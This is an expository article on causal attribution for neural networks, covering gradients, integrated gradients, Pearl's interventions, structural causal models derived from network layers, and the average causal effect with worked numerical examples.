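# Causal attribution in neural networks: Pearl's interventions, average causal effects and stability

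## What attribution asks, and how gradients and interventions answer it

Attribution methods explain a neural network's output by scoring how much each part of the input, such as a pixel of an image or a line of a loan application, contributed to it. Researchers have proposed dozens of these methods, and many of the best-known ones for neural networks use derivatives, which measure how fast the output changes as an input changes. A smaller line of work starts from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causation. It defines an input's contribution as the effect of an intervention, measured by setting the input to a chosen value from outside and observing what happens to the output.

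### Scores for a known function

After training, a network's weights are fixed, and the network is a function $f$. It maps input features $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ to a number, such as the probability that a photograph shows a fireboat. Anyone who has the network can compute $f$ at any input, including inputs that never occur in practice. But even though the whole mechanism is open to inspection, it can still be unclear what a good attribution would look like.

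Attribution is fairly easy for a linear function such as $2x_1 + 3x_2$, since the first term depends only on $x_1$ and the second only on $x_2$. It is harder when features interact, as in the product $x_1x_2$, because no part of the output can be attributed to one factor alone.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define an attribution relative to a second input $x'$, the baseline. It is a list of numbers $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$ in which $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to the prediction $f(x)$. The definition doesn't specify how to measure a contribution, and different methods measure it differently. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a result across six methods and four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They conclude that no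 attribution method is free of assumptions, so a score is meaningful only together with the choices behind it.

Attribution methods can score training examples and internal components, such as single neurons, as well as input features. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats all three tasks as versions of the same problem.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

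The simplest score is the plain gradient, the partial derivative $\partial f/\partial x_i$ evaluated at the given input. Simonyan and colleagues applied it to image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013). A single backward pass through the network, the same computation that training uses, gives the derivative of a class score with respect to every pixel. Displayed as an image, these derivatives form a saliency map.

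Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-variable network on which this score goes wrong. Let $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero. The function rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and is flat after that. The gradient at $x = 2$ is therefore 0, even though moving $x$, the only feature, from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

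The gradient is a valid measurement of what a small change to the current input would do. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, call this sensitivity and distinguish it from attribution. They tested both on a network that forecasts the Lorenz-63 system, a set of three equations that is the standard small model of chaos, and derived from the equations alone what the sensitivities and attributions should be. The families of methods measured different things, so it made no sense to rank them as rival estimates of one true explanation. The network's scores could also be furthest from these derived values where its forecasts were best, so a good forecast doesn't guarantee that the network has learned the physics.

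Integrated gradients (IG), the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, repairs the flat-function problem with the help of the baseline:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The path runs in a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$, changing all the features at once, and $\alpha$ is the fraction of the way covered. The integral averages the derivative with respect to $x_i$ along this path, and the factor in front is the distance $x_i$ moves. In the example above, with baseline 0 and input 2, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average is 1/2 and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, as it should be. In practice, a sum over a finite number of steps replaces the integral, which Sundararajan and colleagues say takes 20 to 300 calls to the network.

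The scores always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness, which is useful when the output is a quantity to be divided up, such as an insurance premium. IG is not the only method with this property. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) explains that any smooth path from baseline to input gives scores with the same total, and only the division among the features changes. Sundararajan and colleagues justify the straight line by symmetry, proving that it is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two features with interchangeable roles and equal values. Michiels and colleagues object that both IG and its variant with many baselines treat the features as independent along the path, even where one causally affects another.

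The baseline is the more troublesome choice. Sundararajan and colleagues justify using one by arguing that people blame a cause by comparing what happened with a case in which the cause was absent. The baseline represents that absence. They suggest a black image for vision and an all-zero embedding (the list of numbers that represents a word) for text. Sarpong and Commey also list the average input, a random training example and a blurred copy of the image as common choices.

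None of these baselines represents pure absence. With a black baseline, the factor $x_i - x_i'$ is zero for a black pixel in the photograph, so the pixel's score is zero even if the network recognises the object by its blackness. *FRInGe* (2026) describes baselines as encoding different notions of "missingness". Changing only the baseline nearly doubled IG's quality score in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026). On the same network and 500 ImageNet photographs, the score (higher is better) was 0.156 with an all-zero image, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy.

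### Seeing a value and setting it

Pearl built his theory around the difference between changing an input and observing it. A derivative concerns changing an input, while a data set records inputs that somebody observed.

Pearl's causal framework is based on the structural causal model (SCM). *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) defines an SCM as a set of observed variables, background variables that represent outside factors, a function for each observed variable that computes it from its direct causes and the background variables, and a probability distribution over the background variables. Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect produces the causal graph.

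The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates interventions with a gas grill. The gas level equals the knob setting (0 to 3) if the gas is connected, and zero otherwise. The flame equals the gas level if someone presses the igniter. The meat, if it is on the grill, cooks according to the flame. With the knob at 3 and everything else in place, the flame is 3 and the meat comes out well done. Suppose someone then forces the flame down to 1 by some outside means. To model this, we replace the equation for the flame with "flame = 1" and leave the other equations alone. The meat now comes out rare, but the gas level stays at 3, because an intervention affects only variables downstream of the one it sets.

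By contrast, a guest who walks past and sees the flame at 1 can infer from the original equations that the gas level is also 1. Forcing the flame to 1 gives no information about the gas level and does not change it.

Pearl writes $do(X = x)$ for the operation that forces $X$ to equal $x$ by replacing the function for $X$ with the constant $x$ and keeping the rest of the model unchanged. The probability of $y$ is $P(y \mid x)$ after seeing $x$ and $P(y \mid do(x))$ after setting it. The two often differ when $X$ and $Y$ have a common cause. If that cause is unobserved, this is confounding. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) describes confounding as the presence of unobserved causes of two or more variables.

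The difference matters even in very small networks. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) consider two binary features that are always equal, each being 0 or 1 with probability 1/2, as if someone recorded the same fair coin flip twice, as $X_1$ and as $X_2$. The network $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$ outputs the first feature and ignores the second.

Suppose someone observes that $X_2 = 1$. The coin must have come up 1, so $X_1$ is 1 too, and the expected output is 1. Suppose instead that someone sets $X_2$ to 1 by hand. This cuts $X_2$ off from the coin and does nothing to $X_1$, which is still 0 or 1 with equal probability:

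$$\mathbb{E}[f \mid X_2 = 1] = 1, \qquad \mathbb{E}[f \mid do(X_2 = 1)] = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The expected output was 1/2 before any observation or intervention. Observing $X_2$ changed it, while setting $X_2$ left it at 1/2. Both results are correct, since a person who knows $X_2$ can predict the output perfectly, but only the result of setting $X_2$ reflects that $x_2$ plays no part in computing the output. The same difference arises with a biased coin. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) includes a machine-checked proof for a hidden cause that determines both $X$ and $Y$ and equals 1 with probability $p$, for any $p$ strictly between 0 and 1. Observing $X = 1$ makes $Y = 1$ certain, while setting $X = 1$ leaves the probability that $Y = 1$ at $p$.

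No amount of ordinary data would show which of the two numbers the network reads, because the two columns of the table are identical. Pearl's general rule is that passive observation alone cannot settle questions about interventions, however large the data set. But we can intervene on a network. If we feed it the pair (0, 1), which the coin never produces, we see that the output is 0.

Here the gradient gives the same answer as setting $x_2$. The derivative of $x_1$ with respect to $x_2$ is 0 everywhere, whatever the correlation between them in the data. The answers agree because a partial derivative measures the effect of a small intervention, in which one input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. *Neural Network Attributions* (Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues, 2019) defines the individual causal effect of setting $x_i$ to $\alpha$ as the network's output with that one change,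 minus its output on the original input. If the inputs do not cause one another, dividing this effect by the size of the change and letting the change shrink to zero gives the partial derivative.

When the network itself is the system being studied, the plain gradient is already an interventional quantity, so Sarpong and Commey go too far when they class all gradient-based methods as computing "associational quantities". Their warning holds for the world outside the network. The gradient of a credit model with respect to income does not estimate how a pay rise would change an applicant's real chance of defaulting.

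### A product of two inputs

Even if gradients are a kind of intervention, a causal method may add something to them. The argument begins with the function $f(a, b) = ab$, which Chattopadhyay and colleagues use. Suppose $a$ is uniform on $[0, 10]$ and $b$ is independently uniform on $[0, 100]$. Because the two features have no common cause, observing a feature's value and setting it to that value give the same distribution of outputs, and every remaining difficulty comes from the interaction between the features. The inputs to explain are $(3, 5)$, with output 15, and $(3, 100)$, with output 300.

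The partial derivative of a product of two factors with respect to one factor is the other factor. The gradient is therefore $(5, 3)$ at $(3, 5)$ and $(100, 3)$ at $(3, 100)$.

For IG, Chattopadhyay and colleagues take the baseline $(2, 2)$. On the way from there to $(3, 5)$, the derivative with respect to $a$ is the current value of $b$, which rises steadily from 2 to 5 and averages 3.5. Since $a$ moves by 1, its score is 3.5. The derivative with respect to $b$ is the current value of $a$, which averages 2.5, and $b$ moves by 3, so its score is 7.5. The two add up to 11, the difference between 15 and the baseline's output of 4. The same steps for $(3, 100)$ give 51 and 245. (The paper prints 3.4985 and 7.4985 for the first pair, evidently the result of approximating the integral by a sum.)

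Both earlier warnings about IG apply even here. If one moves $a$ first and $b$ afterwards on the way to $(3, 5)$, the scores are 2 and 9. In the opposite order they are 5 and 6. The total is 11 each time, and the straight line comes out halfway. Changing the baseline does more damage, as the last two columns show for an all-zero baseline and for the population mean:

| Input | Output | Gradient | IG from (2, 2) | IG from (0, 0) | IG from (5, 50) |
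|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 5) | 15 | (5, 3) | (3.5, 7.5) | (7.5, 7.5) | (−55, −180) |
| (3, 100) | 300 | (100, 3) | (51, 245) | (150, 150) | (−150, 200) |

The score of $a$ at both inputs is negative when measured from the mean, because 3 is less than the average value of 5, but positive when measured from $(2, 2)$, because 3 is more than 2.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues object instead that the score of $a$ rises from 3.5 to 51, even though $a$ is 3 in both inputs and the baseline is the same. They consider this misleading and say that the value of $b$ biases the score of $a$. In their view, the entire change in the output is due to $b$.

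A good reply is that the effect of $a$ on a product does depend on $b$. Raising $a$ from 2 to 3 adds 5 to the output when $b$ is 5, and adds 100 when $b$ is 100. Giving $a$ the same score in both cases would be wrong in at least one of them. The change in output from $(3, 5)$ to $(3, 100)$ is due entirely to $b$, but the scores describe a different comparison. If IG is applied to that change, with $(3, 5)$ as the baseline and $(3, 100)$ as the input, $a$ scores 0 and $b$ scores 285.

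Their companion example, the gradient of $x_1 x_2$ at $(5, 1000)$, has a similar weakness. The gradient is 1000 for $x_1$ and 5 for $x_2$, and they object that "in reality" $x_2$ contributed more. But adding one unit to $x_1$ adds 1000 to the output, while adding one unit to $x_2$ adds only 5. The claim that $x_2$ contributed more requires a reference point or a scale. With a baseline of zero, IG splits the output of 5000 evenly between the two inputs.

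The complaint still has some merit. A person might reasonably want a score for "$a = 3$" that does not depend on the accompanying value of $b$, and neither the gradient nor IG provides one. To get it, one has to set $a$ to 3, let $b$ vary as it usually does, and average the output. The result is 3 times 50, or 150, for both inputs. Chattopadhyay and colleagues build their measure, the average causal effect, on averages of this sort. But 150 describes neither case well, since one output was 15 and the other 300.

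Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on who is asking. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) opens with Alice, a woman with bad credit whose loan application a bank rejects without looking at her credit score. Alice wants to know what decided her case. A regulator might want to know how being a woman affects applications at that bank in general, and could find out without learning anything about Alice. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) also distinguishes attribution for a single input from the estimation of causal effects in a population. It chooses the single input, even though its method uses causal graphs and interventions throughout.

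In medicine, the individual question is much harder to answer than the average one. Pearl points out that nobody can re-run an experiment on patients who took a drug to see how they would have fared without it. But we can run a network again on the same input with one number changed. We can therefore directly compute both what setting $a$ to some value does at this input, with $b$ held at 5 or at 100, and what it does on average when $b$ varies.

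## How a neural network becomes a structural causal model

Averaging a network's output over an input $b$ while holding $a$ at a chosen value requires a rule for how $b$ behaves when $a$ is set. The rule was obvious in the product example because the two inputs were independent, but real inputs are correlated. Chattopadhyay and colleagues get the rule from a causal model, and they take most of that model from the network itself.

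### From layers to equations

In a feedforward network, where signals run from input to output without loops, every neuron outside the input layer is a function of the neurons in the layer below. Each neuron becomes a variable of the SCM, and its function becomes that variable's equation. The input neurons have no layer below them, so their values depend instead on outside noise $U$, which stands for whatever process produced the data.

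A network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output then looks like this:

$$x_1 = g_1(U), \qquad x_2 = g_2(U)$$

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad y = h_1 - h_2$$

All the randomness enters through $U$, and the input values determine every other value in the network. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) writes out a small network in nearly the same way but treats the input itself as the outside variable, which is enough for interventions on hidden neurons. Chattopadhyay and colleagues give the inputs equations too, because they want to intervene on inputs and an intervention replaces a variable's equation.

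Next they remove the hidden neurons by substitution. Here one step is enough:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

In a deeper network, they repeat the step layer by layer, from the output down, until only inputs and outputs remain. The reduced model gives the same output as the full model under every intervention on the inputs. With $x_2 = 1$, for example, setting $x_1$ to 0 gives $y = 1$ in both models. But the reduced model has no $h_1$ to intervene on, so methods that study internal components need the full model.

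### Why the other inputs stay as they were

Setting $x_1$ to a value $\alpha$ replaces $g_1$ with a constant. Chattopadhyay and colleagues work out what happens to $x_2$ using d-separation, Pearl's graphical test for independence. Two variables are d-separated, and therefore independent, when every path between them in the graph is blocked. A path is blocked if it contains a variable where two arrows meet head to head and neither that variable nor any of its effects is observed, or if it contains an observed variable where the arrows do not meet head to head.

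Only two kinds of path connect one input to another. The first runs through the noise, $x_1 \leftarrow U \rightarrow x_2$. It is open in ordinary data, which is why the inputs are correlated, but the intervention deletes the arrow from $U$ to $x_1$ and so destroys the path. The second runs through the output, $x_1 \rightarrow y \leftarrow x_2$. Two arrows meet at $y$, which nobody has observed, so this path has a block on it. The intervened input is therefore independent of every other input:

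$$P(x_j \mid do(x_i = \alpha)) = P(x_j) \quad \text{for every } j \neq i$$

As Janzing and colleagues stress, the other inputs also keep their correlations with one another, because the intervention breaks only their link to $x_i$. The method therefore needs much less computation, since the means and covariances of the other inputs can be estimated once from the training data and reused for every intervention.

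The paper is not quite consistent about the noise. Its proof that every feedforward network has an SCM gives each input a separate, independent noise term, which would make the inputs independent from the start. The main text allows one noise variable to affect several inputs, and the path argument covers that more general case.

This causal model depends on the assumption that inputs may share causes but do not cause one another. The proof assumes this by attributing all dependence between inputs to common outside causes, although Chattopadhyay and colleagues write that their propositions "induce" this setting. An intervention deletes the arrows into a variable but leaves those going out of it, so if there were an arrow $x_1 \rightarrow x_2$, setting $x_1$ would also change $x_2$.

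The assumption that inputs do not cause one another has a simple defence for images: someone can paint one part of a picture an odd colour without changing the neighbouring pixels. Neighbouring pixels usually match because the same object produced them both. The defence is much weaker for a loan application, where years of education influence income. Some later methods, such as the one in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026), therefore model the causal structure of the inputs.

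The argument also covers only the raw inputs. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* points out that people often want explanations in terms of high-level features, such as whether a photograph contains a bird, and that hidden common causes are then a problem again. For example, a photographer who goes to a lake takes pictures of both ducks and water. If the network reacts to the water but the explanation includes only the ducks, the trip to the lake is a hidden common cause of the ducks and the network's output.

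### Networks that feed on their own output

A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a hidden state forward. It contains a loop when drawn as a single graph, and an SCM with loops may not define a unique probability distribution. Unrolling the network in time removes the loop, because each step gets its own copy of every neuron and arrows run only forward.

The feedforward treatment still works for a recurrent network if the input at every step comes from outside the network. But some recurrent networks use their own prediction as the next input, for example when they forecast a trajectory. The input at step $t$ then affects the output at step $t$, which becomes the input at step $t+1$. Because earlier inputs affect later ones, the training-data averages for later inputs are wrong after an intervention on an earlier input.

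Chattopadhyay and colleagues handle this case by simulating new sequences. They take every training sequence up to step $t$, overwrite the chosen input at that step with $\alpha$, and leave the earlier steps unchanged, since an intervention cannot change the past. They run the network, append its output as the next input, and repeat. The means and covariances of these simulated sequences replace the ones from the training data. This requires a pass through all the training sequences for each value of $\alpha$, so they look back only a limited number of steps and use the gradients to estimate that number.

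They tested the method on NASA flight recordings, using a network that predicts a flight's trajectory and a look-back of about 20 seconds. On one flight, a slippery runway kept the pilot from braking in time, and the aircraft accelerated steeply after touchdown. The attributions for sideways acceleration 60 seconds after touchdown pointed to sideways and forward acceleration, pitch and roll up to seven seconds earlier, which agreed with the flight recorder report. IG's maps for this flight and a normal one looked more alike than the causal attribution maps did. This is weak evidence because it comes from a single anomalous flight judged by eye. The re-simulated flights are also the network's own predictions, so they show how changing an input affects those predictions, not how a real aircraft would have moved.

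### The number and the thing it records

Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, recall a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die, because the hospital sent them directly to intensive care, where they got better treatment. Changing the asthma entry from "no" to "yes" does lower the model's predicted risk, but a doctor who concluded that asthmatics could safely go home would be dangerously wrong.

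Janzing and colleagues separate the two matters with two sets of variables. $\tilde{X}_i$ is a feature of an object in the world, such as whether the patient has asthma, and $X_i$ is the number that goes into the program. $Y$ is the program's output, not what happens to the patient. Normally $X_i = \tilde{X}_i$, with an arrow from the true feature to the number. An intervention on $X_i$ cuts this arrow and leaves the patient and all the other numbers on the form unchanged.

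On this reading, the paintbrush argument is unnecessary. Education may well cause income, but typing a different number into the education field doesn't change the income field. In a feedforward network, no input number causes another, even if the real features do, so the independence result holds by construction. The recurrent network that uses its own output as input is an exception, because it computes one input from another.

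Separating the features from the numbers fed into the model narrows the question. For this reason, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) do not separate them in *Causal Shapley Values*. They want the season to get credit for its effect on predicted bicycle rentals through the temperature, even if the temperature is the model's only input.

In the slides *Causal Perspectives on “Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables...”*, Zhao (2024) calls the two tasks "explaining a machine" and "explaining the real world". Confounding is not a concern for the machine, because its output depends only on its inputs. Real outcomes have other causes too. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) notes that, as a result, the features' interventional contributions to a real outcome add up only to its expected value, which differs from the actual outcome in almost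 every individual case.

### What a claim about the world requires

An intervention on the program can still be evidence about the world if further assumptions hold. Zhao and Hastie start from a coincidence between two formulas. The statistician Jerome Friedman introduced the partial dependence plot in 2001 as a way to visualise a trained model $g$. It fixes some features $X_S$ at a value $x_S$ and averages the model's output over the remaining features $X_C$ as they occur in the data. Pearl's back-door adjustment estimates the effect of a real intervention from observational data, and it has the same form:

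$$\text{Partial dependence:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{X_C}\big[g(x_S, X_C)\big]$$

$$\text{Back-door adjustment:}\quad \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \mathbb{E}_{X_C}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_S = x_S, X_C]\,\big]$$

If $g$ predicts the average of $Y$ accurately, the two right-hand averages are equal. But the adjustment is valid only if $X_C$ meets the back-door criterion, which requires that no variable in $X_C$ be an effect of $X_S$ and that $X_C$ block every path between $X_S$ and $Y$ that starts with an arrow into $X_S$. Roughly, the recorded features must account for all common causes of $X_S$ and $Y$. Predictive accuracy cannot establish this, so Zhao and Hastie ask for a causal diagram based on knowledge of the field, a good model and suitable plots. Zhao's slides add that the data must cover the relevant combinations of values. A program returns a number even for combinations with no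 observed outcome.

Zhao and Hastie apply this to house prices in 506 areas of Boston. To estimate the effect of air pollution, they assume that pollution does not cause any of the other recorded variables, such as crime or the number of rooms, and that these variables block all back-door paths. Plots from three learning algorithms suggested that prices hardly respond to nitrogen oxides until the concentration reaches about 0.67 parts per 10 million, and then drop. Zhao and Hastie leave open whether the drop is causal or comes from confounding that these variables do not block.

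The criterion fails for distance to the city's employment centres, because location can influence crime and other recorded variables. Houses farther out cost more in the raw data, but in the model, moving a house farther out with everything else fixed lowers its price, mainly very close to the centres. Both results can be right, because people may pay to avoid crime and still prefer the more central of two otherwise identical houses.

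Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, ask when a simpler test identifies direct causes in the world. The test switches a yes-or-no feature from 0 to 1 in every case, holds the other features fixed, and averages the change in the prediction. They argue that the average is nonzero for direct causes of the outcome and for nothing else, provided that:

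- the independences in the data match the causal graph exactly, a condition known as faithfulness;
- the model reproduces the conditional probabilities in the data exactly;
- no relevant variable is missing;
- none of the features is an effect of the outcome.

Under these conditions, a nonzero average indicates a direct cause. But a direct cause can also have an average effect of zero, because its effects can cancel. For example, a drug might raise the chance of recovery by 30 percentage points in half the patients and lower it by the same amount in the other half. Faithfulness doesn't rule this out, because the drug and recovery can still be correlated if doctors prescribe the drug more often to one half.

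Missing variables are the larger problem in practice. In Cheng and colleagues' example, a model may predict more drownings when someone raises the figure for ice cream sales. If the data include the hot weather that causes both, an exact model no longer depends on the sales figure, so changing it has no effect. If the weather is missing, ice cream sales become what they call a proxy for an unobserved direct cause, and under their weaker theorem for this situation, proxies count as suitable substitutes. That may be fine for judging whether a model has picked up something relevant, but not for choosing real interventions, since banning ice cream would not prevent drownings.

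Their simulations used random causal graphs with known true causes. Agreement between the true direct causes and the features with nonzero effects was above 90% when no causes were hidden, 84% to 99% when each hidden cause had an observed stand-in, and around 70% when six hidden causes had no stand-in. Their printed formula for agreement can never give less than 100%, so these figures are presumably the share of true causes that the test found. That measure would ignore false positives, which are the main risk when interpreting a model causally.

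On simulated car insurance data, two models were equally accurate, at 98.6%, but ranked the indicators differently. In a logistic regression, the six indicators with the largest effects all belonged to direct causes of the cost. In a random forest, indicators of accident severity, which was not a direct cause, ranked fourth and fifth. The true causes were the same for both models, so at least one of the rankings is a poor guide to them, and the models' equal accuracy doesn't show which.

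### Whether the notation adds anything

A sceptic can object that a program doesn't need this formalism, because the function $f$ is known, anyone can run it on any input, and $do(x_1 = 3)$ just means setting the first input to 3. Similarly, Bleher (2026) argues in *The Tangled Web They Weave* that intervening on a hidden neuron reveals a causal link to all the neurons downstream, which only reproduces the network's known architecture.

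For a single case with all the other inputs held fixed, the sceptic is right. The effect is a difference between two values of $f$, and the notation is shorthand for it. An average is different, because $f$ alone doesn't determine it. Take the two features from the coin example, which are always equal, and let the network compute $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$. With $x_1$ at 1 the output equals $x_2$, so the expected output depends entirely on what $x_2$ does:

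| Situation | Behaviour of $x_2$ | Expected output |
|---|---|---|
| Someone observes $x_1 = 1$ | always 1 | 1 |
| Someone sets $x_1 = 1$; the inputs share a cause | 1 half the time | 1/2 |
| Someone sets $x_1 = 1$; $x_2$ copies $x_1$ | always 1 | 1 |

All three rows use the same function and data. Running $f$ more times would not determine which number to report, because we must first choose which values of $x_2$ to feed in. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) therefore defines the causal model as the network together with a distribution of inputs.

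Zhao gives an example in which even individual effects differ. $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent random signs, each $+1$ or $-1$, and the output is $X_2$. If $X_1$ has no causal effect on $X_2$, flipping $X_1$ leaves the output unchanged. If $X_2$ is instead the product of $X_1$ and a third random sign, flipping $X_1$ always flips the output, although the data look the same in both cases.

The objection still has some force, since Friedman wrote down the right average without any causal notation. One reason his formula was attractive is that it recovers the separate terms of an additive model. The do-notation does, however, give a reason for choosing this average. Someone who writes $do(x_1 = 1)$ and then draws $x_2$ from its usual distribution assumes a graph with no arrow from $x_1$ to $x_2$, and a critic who thinks the arrow belongs there can dispute that specific assumption.

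## The average causal effect of an input

The average causal effect (ACE) is a standard quantity in statistics for a cause that is either present or absent, such as a drug. It is the average outcome if every patient took the drug minus the average outcome if nobody did, or $\mathbb{E}[y \mid do(x = 1)] - \mathbb{E}[y \mid do(x = 0)]$. Most network inputs are not binary. A pixel's brightness, for example, can take any value in a range, and no value obviously corresponds to not taking the drug. Chattopadhyay and colleagues therefore compare the network's average output at a chosen value with its average output over all the values the input could take.

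### The definition and the product example

Suppose the input $x_i$ ranges from $l_i$ to $h_i$. Its causal attribution at the value $\alpha$ is

$$\mathrm{ACE}_i(\alpha) = \mathbb{E}[y \mid do(x_i = \alpha)] - \frac{1}{h_i - l_i}\int_{l_i}^{h_i} \mathbb{E}[y \mid do(x_i = t)]\, dt$$

The first term, the interventional expectation, is the average output when someone sets $x_i$ to $\alpha$ and the other inputs vary as they do in the data. The second term, the baseline, is the average of the interventional expectation over every value $t$ in the range, with equal weight. Equal weights assume no knowledge of which values an outside agent would choose. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also allow other weights, or a single reference value, when better information is available.

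In the product example $f(a, b) = ab$, with $a$ between 0 and 10 and $b$ between 0 and 100, setting $a$ to 3 gives an average output of 150, as before. The average output over all settings of $a$ is 250, so the ACE of $a = 3$ is −100, whatever the value of $b$. Setting $b$ to 5 gives an average output of 25 and an ACE of −225, and setting it to 100 gives an average output of 500 and an ACE of 250.

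The score of $a$ is now the same for both inputs, as Chattopadhyay and colleagues wanted. But the scores no longer add up to anything, because the output splits into four parts:

$$ab = 250 + 50(a - 5) + 5(b - 50) + (a - 5)(b - 50)$$

The second and third parts are the two ACEs. The last part is the interaction, and ACE assigns it to neither input.

| Input | Output minus 250 | ACE of $a$ | ACE of $b$ | Unassigned |
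|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 5) | −235 | −100 | −225 | 90 |
| (3, 100) | 50 | −100 | 250 | −100 |

Chattopadhyay and colleagues accept this and say that completeness is irrelevant because they are measuring the causal strength of each input, not approximating the network by a sum. Still, a reader who added up the scores for $(3, 5)$ would get an output of −75, although the function is never negative on these ranges.

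With the population mean as the baseline, IG's scores are (−55, −180) and (−150, 200). Each score is the ACE plus half of the unassigned part. For this function, the two methods therefore differ only in how they treat the interaction, which IG splits evenly between the two inputs and ACE leaves out.

Both scores also add up small interventional effects, although one is called "causal" and the other "gradient-based". *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) shows that IG averages the effects of tiny interventions along the line from baseline to input, and says IG has "an unambiguous causal interpretation". Kancheti, Reddy and colleagues prove in *Matching Learned Causal Effects of Neural Networks with Domain Priors* (2021) that the slope of the ACE curve at $\alpha$ equals the network's partial derivative at $x_i = \alpha$, averaged over the other inputs. ACE therefore measures these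 effects across the data rather than along a single line. In the product example, the slope of the ACE curve for $a$ is 50, the mean of $b$, while IG uses only the values of $b$ between the baseline and the input.

The ACE also depends on the choice of data and range to average over. If a single unusual record extends the range of $a$ from 10 to 20, the baseline for $a$ doubles to 500 and the ACE of $a = 3$ drops from −100 to −350, although the network and the input are unchanged. The baselines of different inputs can also differ. If $a$ still ranges up to 10 but averages only 2 in the data, the baseline is 250 for $a$ and 100 for $b$, so the two scores are measured against different reference outputs.

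The interventional expectation, as a function of $\alpha$, is Friedman's partial dependence curve, so ACE is that curve shifted vertically to average zero over the range of $\alpha$. Khademi and Honavar (2020) note the connection between causal attribution and partial dependence plots in *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models*. Chattopadhyay and colleagues contribute the causal interpretation of this expectation and a fast way to estimate it.

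### The estimator

A straightforward way to estimate $\mathbb{E}[y \mid do(x_i = \alpha)]$ is to set $x_i$ to $\alpha$ in many rows of training data, run the network on each row and average the outputs. Chattopadhyay and colleagues reject this method because it requires a pass through the data for every value of $\alpha$, and because they expect high variance when there are many inputs.

The concern about speed was fair, but the argument about variance is weaker. The error of such an average depends on the number of rows and on how much the output varies, and the number of inputs matters only if it changes that variation. An output between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so ten thousand randomly drawn rows give a standard error of at most 0.005, whether the network has four inputs or 784.

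Their alternative replaces the network by a quadratic approximation, the second-order Taylor expansion around the mean input. Let $\mu$ be the vector of input means, with its $i$-th entry changed to $\alpha$. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the inputs, with its $i$-th row and column set to zero, because the intervention fixes $x_i$ and cuts it off from the rest. The estimate is

$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid do(x_i = \alpha)] \approx f(\mu) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(\nabla^2 f(\mu)\, \Sigma\big)$$

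Here $\nabla^2 f(\mu)$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The first-order terms of the expansion vanish because deviations from the mean average to zero. The trace sums the products of each second derivative and the matching covariance, so it corrects for inputs that interact and also vary together. For example, if the output is $x_2x_3$ and we intervene on $x_1$, the estimate is the product of the means of $x_2$ and $x_3$ plus their covariance, which is exact. In the running example, the correction is zero because only one input still varies and the product is linear in that input. The estimate $f(3, 50) = 150$ is also exact.

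A full Hessian is expensive, at about one backward pass per input. But the formula needs only the trace, and there is a shortcut to it through the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$, the directions in which the inputs vary independently of one another. Write $\Sigma$ as a sum of terms $v_r v_r^T$, where $v_r$ is the $r$-th eigenvector times the square root of its eigenvalue. The trace is then the sum of the second derivatives of $f$ along the directions $v_r$. Each of these follows from a small step forwards and a small step backwards:

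$$v_r^T\, \nabla^2 f(\mu)\, v_r \approx \frac{f(\mu + \epsilon v_r) + f(\mu - \epsilon v_r) - 2f(\mu)}{\epsilon^2}$$

Chattopadhyay and colleagues put all the forward steps in one batch and all the backward steps in another, so they count three forward passes in total. On a network with four hidden layers trained on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, one computation took 0.04 seconds instead of 3.04, and the results nearly matched the exact trace. They set $\epsilon$ to $10^{-6}$, which makes the numerator around $10^{-12}$, so the calculation needs double-precision numbers.

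The derivation assumes smooth activation functions, and many networks use ReLU, including the one in the paper's own first experiment. A ReLU network is piecewise linear up to its last layer. Its second derivative is zero wherever it exists, so the whole correction disappears and the estimate reduces to one forward pass at the mean input, with $x_i$ changed to $\alpha$. (A sigmoid or softmax on the output adds some curvature, but only its own.)

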